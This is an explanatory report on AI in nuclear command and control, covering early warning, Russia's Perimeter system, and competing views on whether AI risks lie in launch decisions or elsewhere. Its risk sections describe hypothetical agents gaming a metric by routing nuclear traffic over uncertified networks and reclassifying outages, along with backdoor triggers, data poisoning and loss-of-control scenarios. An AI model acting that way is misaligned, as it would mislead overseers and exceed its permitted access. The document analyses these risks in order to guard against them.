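# AI in nuclear command: how soon more capable agents could bring new risks, and what lasting safeguards would require

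## How nuclear command works and where AI can enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it, and the American one is the best documented. It has an estimated 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and the Pentagon is now replacing many of them. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising these systems to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

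The new equipment will arrive while artificial intelligence improves from month to month. Some analysts fear that AI agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, will reach nuclear command before governments have rules for them. Others expect people to keep making launch decisions, and still others think AI could make nuclear forces safer. Much of this disagreement arises because people have different parts of the nuclear command system in mind.

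The command system is built to meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never work without that order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system, calls this the "always/never rule". The two demands can conflict, because giving more officers the power to launch makes retaliation more certain but also makes an unauthorised launch easier.

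### From sensor to launch crew

Early warning is the detection and first analysis of a possible attack. If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, American satellites in high orbits detect the heat of its engine, and ground radars begin to track it some minutes later. US practice requires both kinds of evidence before the system treats an attack as real, because two sensors that rely on different physics are unlikely to produce the same error. For example, a reflection that triggers a false detection in an infrared sensor should not affect a radar.

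Computers already do much of the work of detecting and assessing a missile attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, explain that the system automatically raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold. Software then calculates each weapon's path, likely point of impact and time to arrival, while other tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon review the result and begin a series of scripted conference calls. Participants use the early calls to assess the data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference links the president with the defence secretary and senior commanders.

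A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and communications equipment. The president carries the "biscuit", a card of identifying codes. To order a strike, the president chooses either a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. According to Brookings (2020), the order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and the defence secretary or another official generally verifies that it came from the president. This check does not cover whether the order is wise.

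The command centre then turns the order into a short encrypted emergency action message and sends it by several routes at once. Satellites and radio carry it to missile crews and bombers, and aircraft trailing very long antennas transmit at frequencies low enough to reach submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with codes they already hold under seal, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, which open only with the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a missile in flight.

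Hays gives as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for missiles launched from closer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on nuclear command puts the flight time from Russia at about 30 minutes, and at perhaps half that for missiles from submarines near the coast. Detection, assessment, conferences, the decision and the launch must all fit within that time, which leaves the president less than 10 minutes to decide. The service's 2024 *Defense Primer* repeats this estimate. People often mistake the 15 to 30 minutes of warning for the time the president has to decide.

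Those 10 minutes apply only if a president wants to fire before the enemy warheads land, which *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* calls "launch under attack". Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) point out that other nuclear decisions may allow hours or days, and that a president can always wait, though waiting may leave the country worse off. American governments deliberately leave rivals uncertain about which course they would take.

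Russia's command chain has different safeguards. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a conference call that probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Together they can issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the system physically cannot pass on a launch order. The preliminary command connects the channels needed to do so, but does not itself launch anything. Soviet practice was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably survived, although Russian doctrine since 2020 has also mentioned launching on warning data alone.

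### Perimeter and the long history of automation

This chain has been partly automated almost from the start. Hays traces the automation to the American SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s, whose computers processed radar data, and to satellites that by the 1970s could automatically separate missile plumes from background heat. Russian designers went further. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the Russian system raises its threat level automatically, and that its designers removed a channel through which operators had judged the satellite picture by eye. The designers argued that highly trained specialists write and repeatedly test the algorithm, while the operator has less training and may be under emotional strain. An operator can still argue that a warning is false and that superiors should block it.

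The best-known case is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union introduced in 1986 and which the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 was still on duty. It is meant to preserve the country's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, even if the attack kills the country's leaders. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports how it works, based on an explanation by Valery Yarynich, who helped build it. Officials switch the system on in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they find any, the system tries to contact the political and military leaders, and if nobody answers, the conditions for retaliation are met.

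The order then travels by rocket. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russian designers and American officials. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would fly over the missile fields and launch the surviving missiles without any action by local crews.

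Accounts differ on how much Perimeter leaves to people. Blair wrote that a small team carries out some mechanical procedures and that everything else is automatic. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, also describe an automated system that needs no real-time command from national leaders. But Podvig found in Soviet documents that officials in the 1980s only discussed a fully automatic mode, the "Dead Hand" of popular accounts, which they would have activated in a period of threat after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never ran that way, so someone in the chain would still have had to assess the situation. The documents are better evidence on this point than interviews, and Yarynich also denied that the system was wholly automatic. It is unknown how much freedom the people in the reserve command post would have.

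In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, examines why a state would build automation into nuclear command. A government that fears losing its leaders can name clear successors or let commanders fire on their own authority, and the United States has done both. The Soviet Union had no clear succession and little trust between civilians and officers, so it chose what Long calls an algorithmic form of delegation. A state in that position may want automation for reasons that have little to do with how good the software is.

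### Four kinds of software

On Yarynich's account, Perimeter is a rule-based system, meaning that a machine applies if/then conditions written by people. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically preferred such systems because anyone can trace the reasoning and the same input always gives the same output. Rule-based systems are also fast, but they go wrong when events meet the conditions for a reason that the people who wrote the rules never imagined.

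Machine learning replaces the written rule with a pattern that the system finds in examples. This makes it possible to sort more satellite images than human staff could handle, or to merge many streams of data. One tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture. Machine learning also makes stranger errors than a bad rule does, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) lists several of them. A change too slight for a person to notice in an image can alter the system's answer. An attacker can plant misleading examples in the training data. Performance also drops when conditions differ from those in training, which is a problem here because there is plenty of data on test launches but none on a large nuclear attack.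 *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) starts its argument from a related difficulty, that people who cannot see how a system reached its assessment cannot be certain the assessment is right.

Language models could summarise intelligence reports, answer a commander's questions or draft options with arguments for and against. These uses are all decision support, meaning software that informs or advises a human who decides. Language models characteristically err by producing false statements that read well, so a faulty one can supply a wrong but reasoned explanation of the whole crisis, not just a wrong label on a radar track as a faulty classifier would. Long shows how such a tool could arrive gradually. American presidents now have a binder of nuclear options, the "Black Book". Someone could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then have the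 software predict what the president is looking for, and then have it recommend a course of action. Each step may be reasonable, but each probably adds risk.

Agents take over whole jobs rather than just answering questions as a language model does. Mishra and Reiner expect teams of specialised agents to divide up complex tasks, and military systems to generate and compare courses of action in seconds. A mistake at an early step can then affect every later step. Agents also sometimes "game" their instructions, meeting a goal as literally stated in a way that defeats its purpose. An attacker might also hide a trigger in an agent that switches it from helpful to harmful behaviour.

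### Where AI could enter

At a roundtable in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists asked more than 60 specialists how AI might enter the nuclear enterprise. It published their eight categories in March. Five match the standard functions of NC3: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force management and force direction. Participants added research, communications and maintenance. They saw research as a lower risk and decision support as a potentially extreme one, but they did not rank the full list. The table orders the categories by how directly an error could affect a launch decision, from least to most direct.

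| Category | What AI would do | Path from an error to a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate the explosion, ageing and safety of warheads | Very indirect: a flawed result would have to survive later human review |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict faults | A missed fault could weaken a sensor or link that others depend on |
| Force management | Help with logistics, training and deployments | Wrong readiness data could distort plans or prompt an alarming movement of forces |
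| Planning | Draft and audit war plans and targeting | The error lies in a plan until a leader selects it |
| Communications | Route messages and rebuild broken links | An order to fire or to stop could arrive late or never |
| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data, including early warning | A false alarm could set the conferences going within minutes |
| Decision-making | Support conferences and advise the president | The error reaches the person who decides, as advice |
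| Force direction | Anything from sturdier links to automated launch | At the extreme, nobody stands between the error and the weapon |

Using AI close to the launch decision does not necessarily make an accident likely. Long thinks AI in early warning would add only a modest risk of false alarm compared with today's partly automated systems. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop went further and counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, but they had rule-based software in mind and grew more worried when discussing systems that generate content. The risk therefore depends on the type of software as well as where it is used.

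The uses of AI in force direction, the sending of orders to the forces, vary most widely in risk. Long puts repairing damaged communication paths at the safe end and redesigning a strike while it is under way at the risky end, even if a president must authorise the system beforehand. Such a system might, for example, assign a second missile to a target when the first fails.

AI can also enter nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a very large number of ordinary military networks and sensors feed into nuclear command or could connect to it. Many links carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. A tool that an agency buys to sort images for conventional operations may end up influencing a nuclear warning. The Federation calls this function creep.

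### Risks over the horizon

False outputs, fooled sensors and poisoned data are present risks that engineers can study in existing systems. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is also a present risk. An over-the-horizon risk would come from AI that is more capable or more autonomous than the systems now in use. Three hypothetical cases show the difference.

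An agent that ran warning analysis from end to end would direct the satellites, interpret the radar returns, add intelligence on whether the adversary's submarines have left port, and write the assessment that the president hears. Software or staff already do something like each of these tasks. But the rule of two independent sensors would protect much less if a single system interpreted both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, warns of errors that spread unnoticed through complex systems and of processing too fast to supervise, whether or not humans remain in the loop.

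Suppose both sides have such agents, and one country disperses its mobile missiles as a precaution. The rival's agent interprets this as preparation for a strike and recommends a higher alert, which the first country's agent interprets as confirmation that dispersing was right. Neither agent has malfunctioned, but the delay between each side's moves is gone. A panellist at the 2026 roundtable valued that delay because slow human and diplomatic channels leave room for restraint.

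The remaining case involves no adversary. Operators tell an agent to keep nuclear communications available at all times and score it on the number of reported outages. The agent finds that it can improve its score by sending traffic through a network not certified for nuclear use, or by reclassifying outages so that they no longer count. The figures look excellent until a crisis exposes the problem. Somebody can check a false output, but here the agent has changed the system itself while pursuing the goal it was given.

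### What a sustainable framework means

A sustainable framework is a set of rules and checks that still works after models, governments and rivals' behaviour change. The Federation of American Scientists used similar language in 2025, calling for "a sustainable process" to guide decisions on AI in NC3.

This definition is hard to meet. Approval of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a system's output takes effect, but a later administration can replace that policy document. Congress added a related statement of policy to the defence authorisation act for 2025, which gives the principle a firmer basis but does not specify how to test whether a particular system complies. A limit that one country observes only because its rival does will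 end when the rival stops observing it.

Nuclear equipment stays in service for decades. The aircraft that would serve as the American president's flying command post entered service in the 1970s, and the Soviet-built Perimeter system stayed in service after the Soviet Union collapsed.

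## The case that the danger is close and rules must come first

AI that enters nuclear command now could stay for decades, along with any mistakes governments make in introducing it. Some nuclear specialists therefore want safeguards in place before AI is used more widely in nuclear work. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, made this case in September 2026 in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. That July, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, met in Rome and adopted a declaration on the subject, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026).

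People who hold this view differ on details, but the strongest version of their argument has five premises:

1. AI agents improve faster than governments can assess them. (A fact about the present, and a forecast that the gap will last.)
2. Commercial firms, not states, set the pace. (A fact.)
3. AI enters nuclear work indirectly, through intelligence, cyber defence, planning and shared military networks. (A fact as regards those fields, but mostly a forecast as regards nuclear decisions.)
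4. Uses spread from harmless tasks to sensitive ones. (A forecast with some precedents.)
5. Embedded systems are hard to remove. (A forecast.)

The conclusion is that safeguards must come before integration.

### Testing lags behind use

Specialists at the February 2026 roundtable said that policymakers often know too little about current AI models to write precise rules for them, and that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave there. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that testing and norms lag behind the development of new uses. Testing is difficult partly because models are "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

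This finding is informed opinion, not a measurement. Firmer evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. It found that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy makes a stronger claim in *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT* (2026), a paper on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It describes a "structural imbalance" in which "capability in deployment is accelerating faster than safety assurance". If the imbalance is structural, hiring more testers will not correct it. The Pentagon's vacancies fit a milder explanation, that oversight is slow because jobs are unfilled. The committee's view would have much better support if a fully staffed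 office still could not finish assessing one model before the next arrived.

The US government led the research that produced nuclear weapons and controlled the safeguards on them, but it is not the main builder of advanced AI. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new pathways to nuclear use among the risks of commercial innovation, though they also see opportunities in it. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release.

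Pentagon officials consider such speed a strength, but four days is very little time for the tests the Federation proposes for nuclear-related AI. Those tests would cover false alarms, deliberate manipulation and how well operators and AI perform together. An office assistant may not need them unless its output is used for more important work.

### How AI enters indirectly

In September 2025 Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote for the Arms Control Association that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought it was "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems.

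The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp similarly told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear operations were a lower priority in the Pentagon's AI work, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office tasks. Yet Williams expects AI used for intelligence and decision support to influence how leaders interpret warnings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Pentagon also plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, which would give information more ways to pass between them.

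Suppose, for example, that the United States is bombing the air defences of a nuclear-armed country. Every night an AI agent reads intercepted messages, reports on satellite images and shipping records, and writes a two-page summary for the officers planning the next day's raids. One intercept mentions fuel trucks leaving a missile base, with a translator's note that this may be a routine exercise. The agent shortens this to "mobile missile units are dispersing". The missing caveat hardly matters to the raid planners, because they are looking for air defences.

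An officer at the regional command copies the sentence into a daily assessment without noting that an AI wrote it. The staff who prepare nuclear warning briefings rightly read this assessment, because it covers enemy missile readiness. The next morning, a satellite detects a heat signature that could be a launch. When the president joins the conference call, officers explain that the reading is ambiguous and that the enemy dispersed its missiles the day before.

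The summary has changed how people interpret the sensor readings, even though no part of the nuclear command system in this example contains an AI agent and the rule requiring two kinds of sensor still applies. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the officers initially put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, and a reading like this one is 100 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The reading raises the chance to about 1%. If the dispersal report has already raised their starting estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same reading raises the chance to about 9%.

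Engineers testing the nuclear systems would not find this fault, because it lies in someone else's tool. Shanahan particularly worries that decision-makers may not know AI has shaped their understanding of events.

Something like the first half of this chain reportedly happened in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the details. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI to write this up as an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft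 were already airborne and troops were preparing to board the ship when officials re-examined the intelligence and found the error.

The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. If it is accurate, an AI error passed through an official report and nearly caused a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state. People caught the error just in time, but a missile warning would have given them only minutes. Three senators have called for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The inspectors general's findings could be much better evidence than the press reports.

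AI output can also reach a president without going through staff. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes an October 2026 letter from two House Democrats. Citing press reports, they wrote that President Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, a commercial chatbot, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president.

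### From harmless tasks to sensitive ones

AI has already spread into work that supports nuclear targeting. Austin Long writes in the Federation of American Scientists' March report that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of satellite images. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, depends on these images. Long has seen no risky results so far, and he thinks the tool may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The danger from further spread is therefore still a forecast.

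General-purpose chatbots are spreading quickly too. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give all three million of its staff advanced AI tools, at every level of classification. More than 1.3 million people used its GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use such tools.

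The Federation proposes "firebreaks" to stop this function creep. An agency would need a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before moving a tool from support work to a more sensitive function. This rule could stop someone from installing the image-sorting software in a warning centre, but it would not stop a sentence from passing from one report to another, as in the example of the missile trucks. To address that problem, Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

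### Why older safety assumptions may fail

Nuclear-armed states have long trusted strict procedures to prevent accidents. Williams writes that three assumptions behind past safety reviews "may no longer be valid" once AI is involved.

Reviewers have assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended. That assumption is reasonable for an electronic lock or a written rule, but less so for machine learning or an agent. Williams adds that AI interacts across nuclear systems and is not a separate piece of hardware, which makes it harder to examine on its own.

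They have also assumed that human judgement remains central. Williams doubts that anyone can define meaningful human control when leaders rely on AI-produced assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. A president might make every decision personally but have little basis for it that is independent of AI.

The remaining assumption is that engineers can adequately test and validate a technology before relying on it. Uneven performance across tasks and frequent new versions weaken this assumption, and no test can reproduce a real nuclear crisis. Shanahan likewise considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation captures the whole command system in such a crisis.

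Williams's claim is cautious, and the strength of her argument depends on which kind of software states adopt. The assumptions still suit a fixed, rule-based program fairly well, but they suit an agent that acts across several networks much less well. She proposes a new generation of fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of nuclear systems.

### Misled people or uncontrolled agents

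People who want rules first fear different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes the worry that a powerful technology will spread through fallible institutions from the worry that autonomous systems will escape human control. Williams and Shanahan write mainly about people being misled, although Shanahan also warns that agents could become hard to predict or restrain. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) fears that commanders under pressure will choose from computer-generated lists of options that omit more creative solutions. He also expects self-improving agents in the near future and thinks they will make catastrophe more likely.

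The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focuses on uncontrolled agents and classifies events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. If an agent sent nuclear messages over an uncertified network and operators quickly stopped it, that would probably be a deviation, but the harm could be far greater if the fault went unnoticed until a crisis.

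They argue that society is likely to reach a "state of vulnerability" unless it manages the pressure to use AI in high-stakes settings, including defence. In this state, AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger.

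Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Their argument is theoretical and concerns AI in general, and they do not estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios. It better supports the claim that the danger will come eventually than the claim that it is close, although they find it plausible that the threat will grow significantly within a couple of years.

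The two fears call for different safeguards. Disclosure helps an officer distrust a summary, but it does not restrain an agent that can reroute messages. Stix and colleagues would limit what an agent can access and what it may do without approval. Those limits would not have protected the officers in the missile-truck example, because the agent there only read reports and wrote a summary, as its operators allowed.

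### Why the rules would have to come first

Governments often introduce a technology and correct the mistakes later. The case for putting rules first is strongest if embedded AI is hard to remove, because corrections could then come too late. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that the window for governing military AI is closing because growing integration and institutional entrenchment make it difficult to reverse course. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports an apparent example. Hours after President Trump declared that the federal government would stop using the AI company Anthropic's tools, American forces used them in a major air attack on Iran.

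But a few hours is not a fair test. Pentagon officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military had kept immediate access to the most advanced AI despite the ban, which suggests that the military can replace one company's model with another's. Doing without AI may be much harder once staffing and the pace of work depend on it. A command could test this by running an exercise at normal speed with its AI tools switched off.

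Another reason to act early is that clear evidence may arrive too late. *Converging Risks* advises policymakers to ask whether they will learn enough to change course before a risk becomes locked in. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in the Federation's March report, suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that makes its power obvious to everyone. He also notes that clear evidence does not always persuade. American aircraft detected traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but President Truman apparently still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb.

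Putting rules first also assumes that nuclear command is safe enough today for governments to wait. Williams acknowledges that nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades with "numerous close calls". If AI could prevent some future close calls, delay would mean losing that benefit, which none of the five premises measures.

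## The case that launch decisions will stay human and the danger lies elsewhere

Some specialists think the debate about AI in nuclear command focuses on the wrong danger. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence writer Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, now or in the future, but that AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war. He wrote the essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, partly in response to headlines about a King's College London study in which language models often chose to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises.

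### Why leaders would keep the decision

Singer thinks launch decisions will stay human mainly for political reasons. Using nuclear weapons would be the gravest decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office are usually confident in their own judgement. He thinks they would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. A democratic leader who proposed letting an AI decide would face a public outcry, and an autocrat would be even less willing to share the decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

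Pranay Vaddi, who used to direct arms control policy at the US National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that if nuclear war were only a matter of calculation, governments could have fed their war plans into a computer long ago, without modern AI. He says the American system instead relies on a president to weigh the politics, including whether the enemy's population would keep fighting after a strike.

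This argument is weaker for governments that distrust their own officers or fear a sudden attack on their leaders. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that automation can centralise power, leaving fewer people who could disobey an autocrat's order to launch. He also expects governments to take more risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, and suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be tempted.

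The Soviet Union had both problems, yet its leaders apparently never adopted a fully automatic mode for Perimeter. This supports Singer's view of the launch decision, but Perimeter shows how much of the process around that decision a worried government may automate.

### Missing data, deception and fixed targets

Singer also sees technical obstacles. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train an AI system on. An adversary would try to manipulate the information the system received, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI resist such manipulation. A country that automated its launch decision would therefore give its enemy a new way to trigger or prevent a launch.

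But these obstacles affect AI-made warnings as much as launch decisions. Missing data also may not stop a government from trying to automate a launch. Perimeter's designers wrote its rules by hand, and a general-purpose language model can generate an opinion on a nuclear crisis without having been trained on data from one.

Singer also argues that AI's speed has little value in nuclear war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, while Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Each side had to find a target, attack it, check the result and perhaps attack again. AI is useful for this work, which Singer compares to finding a needle in a moving haystack. Nuclear planners, however, mostly choose large targets in advance, which he compares to setting fire to a haystack in a field.

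His comparison fits cities and missile silos, but not missiles on trucks. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile launcher hidden in a forest. If intelligence about its position is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. AI that tracks such launchers would be very useful to an attacker and would greatly alarm the country that depends on them for retaliation.

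Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's military, the People's Liberation Army, sent to companies, and writes that none was for using AI in nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because the study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers only public, unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. The military wrote them largely to attract firms outside the traditional defence industry, and none was for a major weapons system. Work on nuclear command would probably not appear among them even if it existed.

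Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to predict political tensions and help set military objectives. They warn that if Chinese leaders came to rely on such software to interpret world events, Washington would need new ways to signal its intentions. They draw no conclusion about nuclear decisions.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese interest extends to nuclear forces. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, lists early warning, command and decision-making among China's interests for both nuclear and conventional forces. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* gives a likely reason. The Pentagon believes that China is building sensors that would let it retaliate before an enemy warhead explodes, which would require people or software to sort large amounts of data quickly. Some Chinese scholars also expect AI to suggest responses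 to commanders. Their articles describe a role for AI that would leave the launch decision with a person, though these articles are not government plans.

### How an arms race could lead to war

Singer accepts that AI raises the risk of war by fuelling an arms race, causing misperception and enabling weapons that give leaders less time to think. In an arms race, each country's efforts to feel safer frighten its rivals. Singer thinks the AI race is especially dangerous because leaders see little value in coming second.

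Falling behind was less dangerous in earlier arms races. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, but its fleet fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many. Singer doubts that any leader would accept having 16% of a rival's AI capability. Leaders also fear that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up.

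*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), explains how this fear could make an attack attractive. It describes a hypothetical country that is permanently behind its rival in AI and can either wait or use force to cripple the rival's AI programme. The country loses little by waiting if AI brings benefits gradually, but if a small lead could suddenly bring decisive power, waiting may look more dangerous than attacking.

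Let *p* be the probability the weaker government assigns to its rival gaining a decisive advantage, *L* the loss it would suffer if that happened, and *C* the loss it would suffer from attacking first. An attack that is sure to work becomes tempting when *pL* is greater than *C*. To use invented numbers, if *C* is 20 and *L* is 30, the government must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will gain the advantage. If *L* is 400, it only has to be more than 5% sure.

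Between nuclear powers, *C* includes the risk of nuclear retaliation, so *C* is normally enormous. An AI race therefore becomes much more dangerous if a government also believes it could prevent its rival from retaliating.

### How misperception could lead to war

All three quantities in the formula are guesses, and AI makes them harder to guess well. Intelligence agencies can count ships and missiles and estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but they can learn little from that size about how well the rival's AI would perform in battle. Singer recalls that Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles. He thinks these mistakes contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

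Leaders can also misjudge whom a new technology favours. Railways and fast-firing artillery helped the defender, but before the First World War many believed they gave the attacker a decisive advantage, and this belief encouraged them to go to war quickly. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI favours whoever strikes first. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest early in a technology's life, when people tend to overestimate how well it works.

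Deliberate deception makes matters worse. Recent Chinese wargames have included battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives. Faked images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Since governments hide their best military AI, rival systems may first interact in a real crisis, when nobody knows how they will affect each other.

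A leader in such a crisis might order an attack without asking a machine what to do. Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, warned that AI could make people believe they will lose if they hesitate (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2018). In that case, he said, AI would make war more likely even though humans were nominally in control.

### Weapons that shorten decision time

Singer's main example of shorter decision time is the boost-glide hypersonic weapon, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. A rocket lifts the weapon, which then separates and glides towards its target, changing course on the way. These weapons are not much faster than intercontinental missiles, but Singer worries that AI-enabled navigation and control help them manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later.

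A president who wants to fire before ordinary missiles land already has less than 10 minutes to decide. Hypersonic weapons would shorten that time, perhaps to almost nothing. Singer writes that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10, but the longer figure is the total warning time.

They may also make warnings harder to confirm. Satellites should still detect the rocket's heat at launch, but ground radars would probably pick up a low-flying glider late, and its course changes would make its target hard to predict. Officers normally need both kinds of evidence, but they might have to choose between acting on the satellite data alone and waiting for the radar until it is too late.

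People also decide badly under such pressure. Singer notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and dropped them later, but a president with five minutes would not have time to reconsider.

Horowitz describes a similar danger in conventional war. If AI makes battles much faster, a government may fear that it will lose before it can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire.

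Time pressure weakens Singer's claim that launch decisions will stay human. The less time leaders have, the more they need software to assess what is happening, and the stronger the case for settling the response beforehand. Even leaders who hate delegating may feel forced to do some of it.

### If submarines become findable

Submarines are the best guarantee of second-strike capability for several countries because they are hard to find in the ocean. They stay in service for decades, so their designers have to guess how well future sensors will work.

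Pruet and colleagues illustrate how AI could upset those guesses. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made 100 years of progress at the old rate, reaching the level planners had expected in 2130. The last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues calculate that sensing science would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life, which implies that it would retire in about 2080.

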